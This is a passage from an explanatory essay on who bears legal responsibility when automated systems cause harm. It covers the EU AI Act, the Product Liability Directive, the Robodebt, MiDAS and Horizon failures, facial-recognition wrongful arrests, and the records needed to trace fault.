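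Even successful suits rarely cost officers money. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in the police cases it studied. Victims are more likely to be compensated when the government pays, but officers then have less reason to check before acting unless the force also disciplines them.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

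The EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system the duties that require control of the design, such as testing, technical documentation, instructions and automatic logging. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. But if the benefits office adapts a general chatbot to score claimants for fraud, it can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

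Responsibility for thresholds is harder to assign. If a supplier ships its software with a low threshold and the office never changes it, both have contributed to the false alerts. If the instructions include a safe range and the office sets the threshold below it, the office has breached its duty. Suppliers should therefore state in the instructions how many false alerts to expect at each setting.

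Contracts often try to settle in advance who is responsible. According to CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), credit agencies typically tell lenders by contract not to decide on a score alone, and financial regulators hold the lender responsible for the loan. CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, argues that the SCHUFA ruling upsets this arrangement and that courts should confine it to similar facts. It suggests that a lender that sets the scoring parameters itself should bear more of the responsibility, which is sensible because the lender controls how the score is produced. The contract term is weaker evidence for holding the lender responsible, since CIPL also acknowledges that lenders commonly refuse applicants at first on a low score alone.

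Regulators can fine companies that break the AI Act, but the Act does not create a right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue for harm caused by an AI system when someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who need to prove fault must therefore rely mainly on national law.

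### When software counts as a defective product

Under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a claimant does not have to prove fault. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

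If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

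The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely to be true. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose an automated eye test in an EU clinic clears a patient who later goes blind. The miss alone does not prove a defect, because a test can meet reasonable expectations and still miss one sick patient in eight. Her claim against the maker might succeed if the software missed far more patients with her type of camera image than the maker had disclosed. If the maker defied a court order to disclose its results for those images, the court would presume the software was defective. She would still need to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved her sight. The maker could not reduce what it owes her by blaming a nurse who also overlooked the disease.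 This rule helps protect the nurse from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure.

The directive would do little for most of the wrongly accused people described in earlier sections. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. A wrongful debt, a refused loan or a night in jail does not qualify by itself. The directive also applies to manufacturers and others who supply or modify a product, so it does not cover an office that only uses faulty software. A claimant who suffers an unlawful automated penalty would do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress caused by a breach of data protection law.

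### Consequences after public failures

Taxpayers, including the victims, paid for most of the compensation after Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, told Parliament in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but did not then commit to a particular sum. A contract that required Fujitsu to pay a share of the losses caused by Horizon's faults would have given it a stronger reason to investigate those faults early.

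In response to these three failures, Australia stopped using averages alone to establish debts, Michigan ended fully automatic fraud findings and later reduced its penalties, and Britain began to reconsider the presumption that computers work. These changes protect future claimants and defendants, but they came too late to stop the original harm from spreading.

Consequences for individuals were fewer and slower. In 2024 an Australian inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. It could recommend penalties such as fines and demotion only for those still in the public service. In Britain, the Post Office's former chief executive lost her CBE, an official honour, in 2024, and police opened a large criminal investigation. Subpostmasters had gone to prison years earlier on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon system. Severe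 punishment of officials is not always right, because staff who fear it may hide errors. But someone who conceals a known fault deserves different treatment from someone who makes an honest mistake, and investigators need records to tell them apart.

### Records that make responsibility traceable

| Record | What it can settle | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The output shown, with other candidates and scores | Whether the software or the person reporting the result misled the official | Dillon's complaint gives one score and no candidate list |
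| The threshold and the database | Whether the settings made weak leads likely | UK police chiefs won't disclose their current threshold |
| The software and model version | Whether an expert can repeat the search | Dillon's amended complaint names no program |
| The reviewer's reasons, and when she gave them | Whether a real review took place | A Reno detective received an order not to write up her findings |
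| The independent evidence, including failed checks | Whether the action had enough support | The officer's file omitted his phone call to Dillon |

The Reno case began when a casino's face recognition system identified a visitor, Jason Killinger, as a man it had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested he might have an accomplice at the licensing agency. A detective later compared him with police footage of the banned man and concluded they were different people. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that, according to court records, she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

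The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard swore that up to half were. A log of each alert and its outcome would have settled the disagreement, and the police could have used it to judge how far to trust the casino.

Reasons are more reliable if the official records them before acting. An explanation written after a complaint may be an honest reconstruction, but it is hard to tell from an excuse.

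The AI Act will require some of these records. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least show when each search took place, which database it used, the picture that led to a match and who verified the result. They need not include the threshold, the scores or the other candidates. Providers and deployers must normally keep logs for at least six months, which can be too short. In Dillon's case, more than seven months passed between the search result and the warrant application, and another two and a half years could easily pass before a trial. A police force should keep the log of any search that leads to an arrest until the case is over and the deadline for suing has passed. It can delete most other searches sooner, to protect the privacy of people it never pursued.

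The original Dillon complaint alleges that an Orlando officer concealed his use of FACES in a warrant application that led to the wrongful arrest of another man, Beau Burgess, in 2025. Courts could discourage concealment by borrowing from the Product Liability Directive. If a public body should have kept a record and cannot produce it, the court would presume that the record supported the accused person unless the body proved otherwise.
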